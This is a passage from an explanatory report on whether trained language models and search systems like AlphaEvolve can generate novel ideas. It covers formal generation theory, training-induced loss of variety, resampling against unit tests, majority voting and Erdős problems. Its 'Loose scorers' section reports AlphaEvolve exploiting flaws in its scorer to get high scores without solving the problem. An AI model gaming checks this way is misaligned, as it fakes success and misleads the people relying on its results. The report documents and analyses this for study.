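With negative examples, meaning strings labelled as outside K, a generator can learn to produce all of K for every countable collection of candidates. Working down the list now succeeds because a candidate that is too large contains some string outside K, and the label on that string eventually rules it out. The generator therefore reaches K after finitely many steps.

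### How much a valid generator can cover

Full breadth is a strict requirement, and a generator that covers much of a language might be good enough. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings of K in a fixed order and measured what fraction of the first N strings the generator ever outputs, as N grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can have a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei found a method whose density always stays above a fixed positive constant while making only finitely many errors, and later raised the guarantee to one half. No method can guarantee more, since the adversary reveals a string for each one the generator outputs and can claim about half of them first. This is consistent with the impossibility result because density counts everything the generator outputs over an endless run, whereas full breadth requires the whole range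 to be available at once.

Letting a generator make more errors, even forever, doesn't always increase its breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) gives a collection for which the best density is zero however many errors the generator may make. The paper also proves that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection from which a generator can succeed at that rate but at no lower one. The collections in that proof are all uncountable, so none of them consists only of languages with finite descriptions, such as grammars or computer programs.

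A generator with an overall density of one half can also leave large gaps. It could skip a run of 1,000 strings, and much further on a run of a million, without changing its density in the limit. In research, such a gap might be a whole neglected topic. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore required coverage in every sufficiently large region. When the strings lie along a line, the best guarantee ranges from zero to one half depending on the language, and one generator can achieve the best value whichever language K is the true one. When the strings are points in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, a generator that achieves the best value for one possible K may have to fall short for another, so its designer must choose which languages to favour.

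### From formal languages to research

In all of these games, an output is valid if it belongs to a fixed language. This describes correct proofs in a formal system well, but not novel ideas, because an idea stops being novel once somebody publishes it, and researchers can disagree about whether an argument on AI safety holds up.

The results also concern worst cases and infinite runs. No scientific literature arrives in an order designed to mislead, and a model that covered 95% of good ideas with a 1% error rate would not contradict the impossibility theorems about exact breadth. The positive results are equally limited, since a guarantee of finitely many errors is of little use if the last one comes after a billion papers. These theorems therefore can't explain the loss of variety that researchers have measured in trained models, although they make some loss less surprising.

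The role of negative examples carries over best to automated research. People seldom write down failed proofs and experiments, so training text contains few of them. A verifier can supply the missing negative examples, as a proof checker does in mathematics. It is less clear how much a limited number of checks helps. For finite collections, *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives a method in which each yes-or-no question about K rules out at least one remaining candidate, which can be slow if there are thousands.

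Feedback also may not reveal when a generator has become reliable. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) let a generator certify its output only when that output is valid under every candidate language that still fits the evidence. They show that for some collections of languages, a generator can become reliable by asking such questions but can never certify its output. A laboratory could likewise have a system that has stopped making mistakes and be unable to prove it.

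A perfect verifier may also check the wrong property. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) modelled mathematics as a language of valuable statements inside a larger language of provable ones. The generator can query a proof checker for the larger language, but sees only examples from the smaller one. The checker lets it avoid every false statement but doesn't identify true statements that are worthless, such as an elaborate identity the team generated that amounts to 1 + 1 = 2. Access to the checker therefore doesn't enlarge the set of collections for which exact breadth over the valuable statements is possible.

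For one family of languages, Li and colleagues calculated how much coverage a generator loses if it may output only finitely many trivial statements. If the existing literature contains 40% of all valuable statements, such a generator can guarantee covering 20% of them, while one with no such limit can reach 80%. To reach 80%, the generator must keep producing trivial statements forever, but their share of the output can shrink toward zero, for example to 1,000 of the first million. The family was built for the proof, so the percentages don't carry over to real mathematics.

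## Experiments on whether training suppresses unusual ideas

Developers train a language model in stages, and any stage could make it repeat familiar ideas. First, next-token training teaches the model to predict text, producing a base model. Most developers then train the base model on human preferences, rewarding the kinds of answers that raters liked. Many add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, mostly mathematics and programming, where a verifier determines whether each attempt earns a reward.

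Each training stage would produce different evidence if it suppressed unusual ideas. If next-token training does, a model trained on the same examples with a different objective should produce more outputs that are both new and valid. If preference training does, a base model's outputs should become less varied after that stage, and raters should prefer familiar answers to equally good unusual ones. If reinforcement learning does, the base model should, with enough attempts, solve some problems that the later model can't solve in any number of attempts.

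### Toy tasks that need a plan

An idea's originality is hard to establish when the model has read much of the internet. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, therefore designed four small tasks in which they could check originality exactly. In one, a hidden graph links each parent to a set of children. The model sees examples of the form (child, child, parent), in which both children belong to that parent, and must then produce new ones. The task imitates puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." "Sneakers" connects "shoes" and "spies", so the writer needs to have it in mind from the start. In another task, the model must produce three points in a graph that are all linked to each other. In the remaining two, it must produce scrambled lists of links that can be rearranged into a circle or a line.

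The score is the number of distinct outputs that are valid and absent from the training data, divided by the total number of outputs. If a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 500 are copies of training examples, 200 are invalid, and the other 300 include 100 repeats, its score is 0.2.

Next-token training handles the pun task badly because the parent comes last. By the time the model predicts the parent, it has seen both children and only needs to find the parent they share. This shortcut is easy to learn and removes any pressure to choose a parent in advance, so the model has to learn directly which second child can follow which first child. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are nearly 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings, and the model needs examples of these pairs. If it planned the parent first, it could learn just the 1,000 links between parents and children instead.

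The alternative objective, teacherless training, hides the earlier tokens and makes the model predict the whole output at once, so it can't use the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues combined it with next-token training in Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The score rose nearly fivefold on the two graph tasks, even though they had chosen the learning rate that suited next-token training. Most of the difference came from less copying, since the model with only next-token training reproduced far more of its training examples. In much smaller models, teacherless training helped little or not at all. A diffusion model, which starts with a fully masked output and fills it in over several steps, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size.

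The team also put a string of random characters before each training example and gave the model new strings after training. The model then produced varied, original outputs even when the software always picked the most likely token. Without the random prefixes, the Gemma model scored close to zero at every temperature they tried. Nagarajan and colleagues do not know why the prefixes help so much. One of their guesses is that a prefix lets the model settle on one plan at the start instead of weighing many at every token.

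This resembles the random dictionary words that Ma and colleagues used to get more varied cache algorithms. For example, "flower" might lead a model to think of a ring of petals and then a circular buffer. The resulting algorithms had up to 36% fewer cache misses than standard human designs and up to 10% fewer than those from other model-based methods, so the added variety included better designs. Ma and colleagues attribute the models' usual preference for textbook designs to next-token prediction. But all three models they sampled had also gone through later training, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

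The toy tasks show that next-token training can be an inefficient way to learn a hidden plan, but not that it makes planning impossible, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data. The tasks also test only a modest kind of novelty, since a new triplet from a fixed graph is closer to a new pun than to a new theory. On news summaries, a more realistic test, the larger models' outputs became only slightly more varied. The experiments left out models that reason before answering. Such models could avoid this obstacle by writing down the parent first, although the team doubts that spelling out candidates is an efficient way to search a large space.

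Other evidence also suggests that next-token training is unlikely to be the only cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that further next-token training on example answers has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Some models were more varied than the target data and others less, and the training could bring both closer to it. This is expected because the training loss rewards calibration.

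### Raters who prefer familiar text

In preference training, developers usually fit a reward model to people's ratings and then adjust the language model to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, so that even a perfect reward model would teach the language model to be conventional. They write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

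r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log p_base(y | x) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, p_base is its probability under the base model, and α measures the bias towards typical text. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model under this reward is

p(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose that α equals β, so that γ is 2, and that the base model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 90% and 10%. Preference training raises the probability of the common answer to about 99% and lowers that of the unusual one to about 1%.

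To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but the preference isn't necessarily a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the whole answer, so we can't tell from them how large γ is in practice.

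The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as answers requested one at a time, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it named California five times and covered 20 states.

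Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports how people rated the variety of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieves nearly all the improvement that comes from asking for a list with probabilities. The same is true of questions with many valid answers, where average coverage rose from 10% to 64% with a list and 67% with probabilities. Poems and stories seem to benefit more from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling no better overall than asking for all the answers at once. Most of the variety was still in the model after preference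 training, and changing the prompt was enough to bring it out.

The variety was also useful in one test closer to research. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each method and used each set to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 27.2% before this training. Afterward it was 26.1% with problems requested one at a time, 30.5% with lists, and 32.7% with verbalized sampling.

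### Similar answers from different companies' models

Asking several models may not get around one model's habits, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a product description, and drew 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two embeddings have a similarity near 1 if the texts mean nearly the same thing. For 79% of requests, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o sometimes used the same phrases to describe a phone case.

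These figures are less striking when compared with the similarity of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found that such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, with 20% to 32% of them above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Randomly paired answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this only as a reference for the scale. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

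Neither team has a usable human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the original answers to a request for a metaphor about time and found that 90% compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. The team tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. In a separate experiment with 15 newer models, asking for startling or non-obvious metaphors cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers the team could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

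Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, ran a similar experiment with scientific hypotheses. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. Hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72 in materials science and 0.76 in biology, compared with 0.64 and 0.69 for hypotheses from different companies' models. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 effectively distinct ones, and taking one from each of ten models raised this to only 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

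Hypotheses from different companies' models are no more similar than the different ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues compared on the same request, though the two sets of texts are too unlike for a close comparison. The count of distinct hypotheses also depends on similarity scores, so hypotheses about the same paper will look partly redundant even if they propose different mechanisms. The small gain from changing models is a more robust finding, and it would also limit a laboratory that runs many alignment agents in parallel. Bisht and colleagues call their results "consistent with" a loss of variety from preference training, but they tested no base models, and shared training text could produce the same convergence.

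### Whether reinforcement learning narrows a model's reach

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it also teaches the model to solve problems it could not solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts passes the verifier. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving a problem in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

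A model can improve on its first attempt and get worse over many. Imagine two problems that a base model solves 1% of the time, and suppose that training raises the success rate on problem A to 50% but lowers it to zero on problem B:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

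Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from several families. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also gave reasonable probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve. AlphaGo's policy network had also become less useful to the search after it was trained to win games.

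One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right final answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest solved problems in GSM8K, an easier benchmark. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, the base model had a sound solution to five of six problems and the trained model to four. Six problems are too few to compare the models, but these results show that the base model's successes were not all luck.

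A more serious objection is that training could make long solutions achievable in practice even if the base model can already produce each step. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will succeed about 12% of the time. For research, this would be a new ability. Benchmarks that a base model can solve within 1,000 attempts can't reveal such gains, and the mathematics models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters and trained mainly on standard problem sets. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment could do more.

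Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts is right, which assumes a perfect filter for finding the right one. That assumption suits a laboratory with a proof checker. If people have to judge the attempts, a model that is right half the time on fewer problems may be more useful than one that is right 1% of the time on more problems.

### Laws that contradict the training data

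Another way to test the limits of training is to put a model in a world where what it has learned is wrong. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, did this in 2026. Its announcement, *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), presents the test as a way to address the debate over whether models can infer new rules or only derive variations on what they have seen.

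*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, one each for physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and causal inference. Each world has about five hidden rules that make experiments give results quite unlike those on Earth. A system called Albert can use three to six simulated instruments in each world. Albert runs one language model in several roles. One role proposes competing hypotheses, another picks which to test, and a third carries out the experiment. The cycle repeats until the system submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

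The newest models in the test found many of the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal rules, but only two of the chemistry rules. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model found. Scores had risen sharply across models released over the previous six months.

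Familiar science would have misled the models here, so they must have found the correct rules largely through their experiments. A language model's probabilities depend on everything in its context, and a law that is very improbable at first can become the most likely continuation after 50 measurements that fit no other law. However, Rowstron and Chadha keep the rules secret, so outsiders can't judge how strange they are. An unfamiliar force law with a familiar mathematical form would be much easier to find than a new kind of concept. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that the worlds might suit language models if language models helped to build them.

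The scoring favours the models as well. Rowstron and Chadha counted the best of three runs in each world and took no points off for false rules. A system that submitted three correct laws and two invented ones would score the same as one that submitted only the three, although nobody in a real laboratory would know which of the five to discard. The test therefore measures whether the generator can reach an unusual truth, but not how many low-probability errors it also produces.

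### Incapable of novelty, or unlikely to produce it

Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* that training for likelihood favours frequent patterns and suppresses rare ones, leaving little room for real novelty even in larger models. They had several models compress 1,045 advertising ideas to a sentence or two and then expand them again. Metaphors and jokes disappeared before the product facts did, and did not return when the models expanded the ideas.

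This is weak support for such a broad claim. A good summary of an advertisement should describe the product and leave out the joke, and no writer could recover the joke from that summary. The main measures also compared each new version with the original advertisement, so a different but equally inventive idea would score badly. Every model tested was a finished product, so the results can't show that likelihood training was responsible.

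The claim that such models cannot produce novelty also conflicts with better evidence. Even small next-token models produced some valid triplets they had never seen, Albert found laws that contradict ordinary science, and AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. If these results were dismissed as recombinations of known elements, much human research would have to be dismissed too.

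The milder claim, that trained models produce unusual ideas less often than they could, has much better support. The evidence is strongest for preference training, where a measured preference among raters, a mechanism and a loss of variety relative to base models all support the claim. Reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems solved by the models that Yue and colleagues tested, though this may not hold for longer or more varied training. Next-token training appears to make some kinds of planning hard to learn, but the direct evidence comes from toy tasks.

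If training mostly makes unusual ideas rarer, a laboratory can compensate by drawing more samples, though how practical this is depends on how it filters them. To have a 90% chance of seeing an idea at least once, it needs about 230 samples if the idea has a probability of 1 in 100, and about 23,000 if training has reduced that to 1 in 10,000. A program that runs unit tests can check 23,000 candidates in an afternoon if each test is quick. A group of alignment researchers could not read that many proposals carefully, so they would find the lost variety much harder to recover.

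## Sampling programs until the tests pass

Unit tests make programming one of the best fields for drawing many samples and discarding most of them. A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. No set of tests covers every input, so some wrong programs pass.

### Weak models and thin tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. The original tests for both sets are thin, but other researchers had written much fuller ones. For each model, the team collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. They accepted the programs that passed the original tests, then used the fuller tests to check which of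 those were correct.

One exercise is to return the positive numbers in a list. A small model, CodeGen-6B, wrote a program that also turned each number into a whole number, so 2.5 would come back as 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, and the program passed them.

The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For several models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

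### Why the number of samples drops out

Suppose 5% of a model's programs for some problem are right, and the tests accept all of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 50 right ones and 95 wrong ones pass, so about 34% of the accepted programs are right. Out of 10,000, 500 right ones and 950 wrong ones pass, which is the same share. The share stays the same because the filtering formula from the start of the report has no term for the number of candidates.

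Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success for a system that draws N samples and submits a random one of those that pass:

P(submitted program is right) = A · (1 − (1 − r)^N).

Here r is the share of all samples that pass, 14.5% in the example, and A is the share of passing samples that are right. The number of samples affects only the chance that something passes:

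| Samples | At least one is right | At least one passes | Submitted program is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 79% | 27% |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% | 34% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 34% |

After about 50 samples, the batch almost certainly contains a correct program, but the system can't tell it from the wrong ones that also passed. Tests that accepted 1% of wrong programs instead of 10% would raise the ceiling on the system's success rate to 84%.

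### The best number of attempts

The formula describes a single problem. Over a whole benchmark the accuracy of accepted programs actually falls as the number of attempts grows, because the problems that need many attempts are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model of this to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of problems are easy, and the model's programs for them are right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and its programs for them are right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the system stops at the first program that passes, these figures imply the following:

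| Attempt | Problems that get a right program | Problems that get a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All later attempts | 4.4% | 7.3% |

By the third attempt, nearly all the easy problems are finished, and programs that pass the tests are more often wrong than right. The system should therefore stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, but keep sampling until a program passes if wrong programs do no harm.

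The team also used the collected samples to measure the best number of attempts under several assumed penalties for a wrong program. It was often below ten, even though they ignored the computation used. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At high enough penalties it was zero. At low penalties, though, some model families, including Code Llama, gained from many more attempts, and the team could not explain the difference. So "below ten" probably shouldn't be treated as a general rule beyond these models and tests.

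In mathematics, too, a larger share of passing solutions is wrong on harder problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers how this share depends on the pass rate. If the check accepts 1% of wrong solutions, about 9% of passing solutions are wrong when one sample in ten passes, and about half are wrong when one in 50 does. At one in 100, a model that is never right would pass just as often. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of samples a problem had needed. Model judges underestimated this share. This is a problem for research, because almost nothing passes on the most interesting problems.

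### What later work found about stronger models

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval samples from 17 models and found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite of the pattern Stroebl and colleagues found. Iyengar presents it as a replication, but the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar, like this report, means the share of wrong programs that tests accept.

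Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. About 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are right, against 88% of the weak model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though each is much more likely to pass. A laboratory that measured its tests on last year's weaker model would therefore overestimate the share of the new model's wrong programs that they reject.

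If a filter gives a score, a simple correction is to set a separate passing score for each model, which isn't possible with a pass-or-fail test. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are trained to rate answers. With the same passing score for both, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the passing score for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, that happened on only nine.

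The ceiling also matters less when the tests are good. CodeContests is a set of competition problems whose public tests rarely accept wrong programs. Success on new problems in this set rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as Iyengar raised the sampling budget from 4 to 256 units per problem.

### Majority votes and rare right answers

Many questions have no test to run. A common substitute is majority voting, in which the system samples many answers, returns the most frequent one, and so discards rare answers by design.

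Suppose each draw has a 5% chance of giving the right answer and a 30% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, with the rest of the probability scattered over other wrong answers. In ten draws, the right answer outnumbers the common wrong one about 3% of the time, and in 100 draws, less than once in 50,000. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, in general, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer as the number of samples grows. If that answer is wrong, the vote's accuracy falls towards zero, even as the right answer becomes almost certain to appear among the samples.

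Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the gap between generating a right answer and selecting it. They sampled 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Selection, the share for which the system returned the right answer, barely increased. The team tried majority voting, a reward model and a combination of the two, and the method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

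Not all of the rare right answers were lucky guesses. The team read 15 solutions marked correct, drawn from five grade-school problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time. Eleven had sound reasoning, one did not, and the other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. That problem was the only grade-school one that the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct appeared unable to solve, because it never gave the wrong official answer in 10,000 attempts.

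A right answer wins the vote if it gets more support than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. Bay and Yearick looked at 256 samples per problem from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 500 competition problems. The batch contained the right answer for 88% of problems, and the vote returned it for 45%. On more than half of the problems the vote got right, the model was usually wrong but its mistakes were scattered. Voting fails when many samples make the same mistake, which seems likely when a widespread belief is false.

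Some error detectors rely on the same signal. They sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and flag any answer that few other samples support. This can catch invented dates and references, since a model's guesses tend to vary between samples. In the example above, however, a detector that flags answers with less than 10% support would flag the right answer and pass the popular wrong one. Agreement between samples is an estimate of the probability the model assigns to an answer, so it can't separate a novel idea from a low-probability error any better than that probability could. A warning that the samples disagree can still be useful, as long as nobody assumes the rare answer is the wrong one.

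### The best of many noisy scores

Research systems often score candidates, for example by accuracy on a benchmark, and keep the one with the highest score. If the scores contain random error, the highest is likely to be an overestimate.

If 150 training methods are equally good and their measured scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true accuracy. If that accuracy is 70% and each method takes its own test of 400 questions, the standard deviation is about 2.3 percentage points and the highest measured score is about 76% on average. A researcher could therefore report a six-point gain where there is none. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of ten to 3.9 for the best of 10,000. Giving every method the same questions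 reduces the bias, because the methods then share some of the luck, but doesn't remove it.

The remedy is to test the winner again on questions that weren't used to choose it. If the methods are equally good, its expected score on those is 70%. If they differ, part of the winner's apparent advantage over the average is real, about half when true quality varies as much as the random error does. But using the new questions to choose among ten finalists brings back a bias of up to 1.5 standard deviations, and measuring how good the final choice is then requires a third set.

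Even with plenty of data, the top score may be a poor guide to the correct answer. Iyengar tested a score that combines the ratings of many models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, well above the rate for answers selected by model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than asking a single judge once.

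### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses scores to decide what its models see next. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scorer that runs any candidate and returns one or more numbers.
2. The software picks an earlier program from a database, along with some others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
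3. A language model proposes an edit to the program.
4. The scorer runs the edited program, often on easy cases first so that it can drop bad candidates cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

Unlike in plain resampling, the base rate of good candidates can rise here, because later prompts contain better programs. When the team instead gave the models the same starting program every time, the results were worse on both problems they tried.

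FunSearch (2023), the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, ran a similar loop on a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It used small models and needed millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can edit whole files. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which involves finding the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

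AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Strassen's method also works recursively on larger matrices, and for 56 years nobody had found a recursive method with fewer multiplications for ordinary real or complex numbers. Applied recursively to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a program that searches for such methods, through 15 successive edits. The scorer rounded the numbers in each candidate to the nearest whole or half number, so that a method that was only approximately right could not pass as exact.

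Most of the results that passed were rediscoveries. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried 67 problems and also reported mostly rediscoveries, with several improvements. One construction, a small set of points in a four-dimensional grid, with the set containing a line in every direction, was nearly the same as one in a paper that the team had not given to AlphaEvolve. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve did much better once the team told it what size of construction was possible. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the 2025 system was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new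 insight.

### Keeping different programs alive

A loop that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill its database with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from two older methods, islands and MAP-Elites. Islands are populations that evolve mostly apart, so a program that scores well early in one can't take over the others. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features other than the score and keeps the best in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. A short program with a mediocre score can then survive because it is the best short one, and a later edit may make it the highest-scoring program overall. An unusual approach can therefore stay in the database for a while without being judged good.

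Scoring programs on several measures also helps, even when the user cares about only one, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures give the models more varied examples. Mixing models helps too. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones. They suggest that a weaker model's ideas are worse on average but add variety.

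### Loose scorers

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scorer instead of solving the problem. One flaw was checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold for the whole function. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the scorer checks only a grid of points, a function that dips below zero between them can get an excellent score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes programs that raised their score by returning an unexpected type of data that the scorer mishandled.

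The loop builds on these errors, unlike the lucky scores in the previous example. A program that exploits a flaw in the tests gets a high score, enters the database, and becomes a model for later programs, so the false positive rate rises during the run. A final test on new inputs won't catch these programs if it has the same flaw.

Novikov and colleagues guarded against both problems in their engineering work. To find a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, they scored candidates in a simulator on past workloads, then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads the search had not used. After Google adopted it, measurements in its data centres showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, in line with the simulator. The scorer for changes to a language model's low-level code compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs.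 The changes sped up a central part of the code by 32%. Random inputs can miss rare failures, so human experts checked that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

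## AI solutions to Erdős's open problems

Mathematics has a stricter filter for errors than programming, because a valid proof covers every case while unit tests try a program on only some inputs. It also has long lists of open problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many conjectures, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting on a public website in 2023. AI developers have since run many systems on the collection. In the best-documented case, people graded the outputs one by one and published the failures along with the successes.

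The label "open" on Bloom's website means only, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician looked for a published solution and didn't find one.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Aletheia uses Google's reasoning model Gemini Deep Think to write a proof in ordinary mathematical English and then check it for errors. If it finds a critical flaw, it starts again. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the loop ends when the checking step accepts a solution or the system reaches a set number of model calls. Google calls the checking step a verifier, but it is really a judge because it relies on a model's assessment of a prose proof.

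| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
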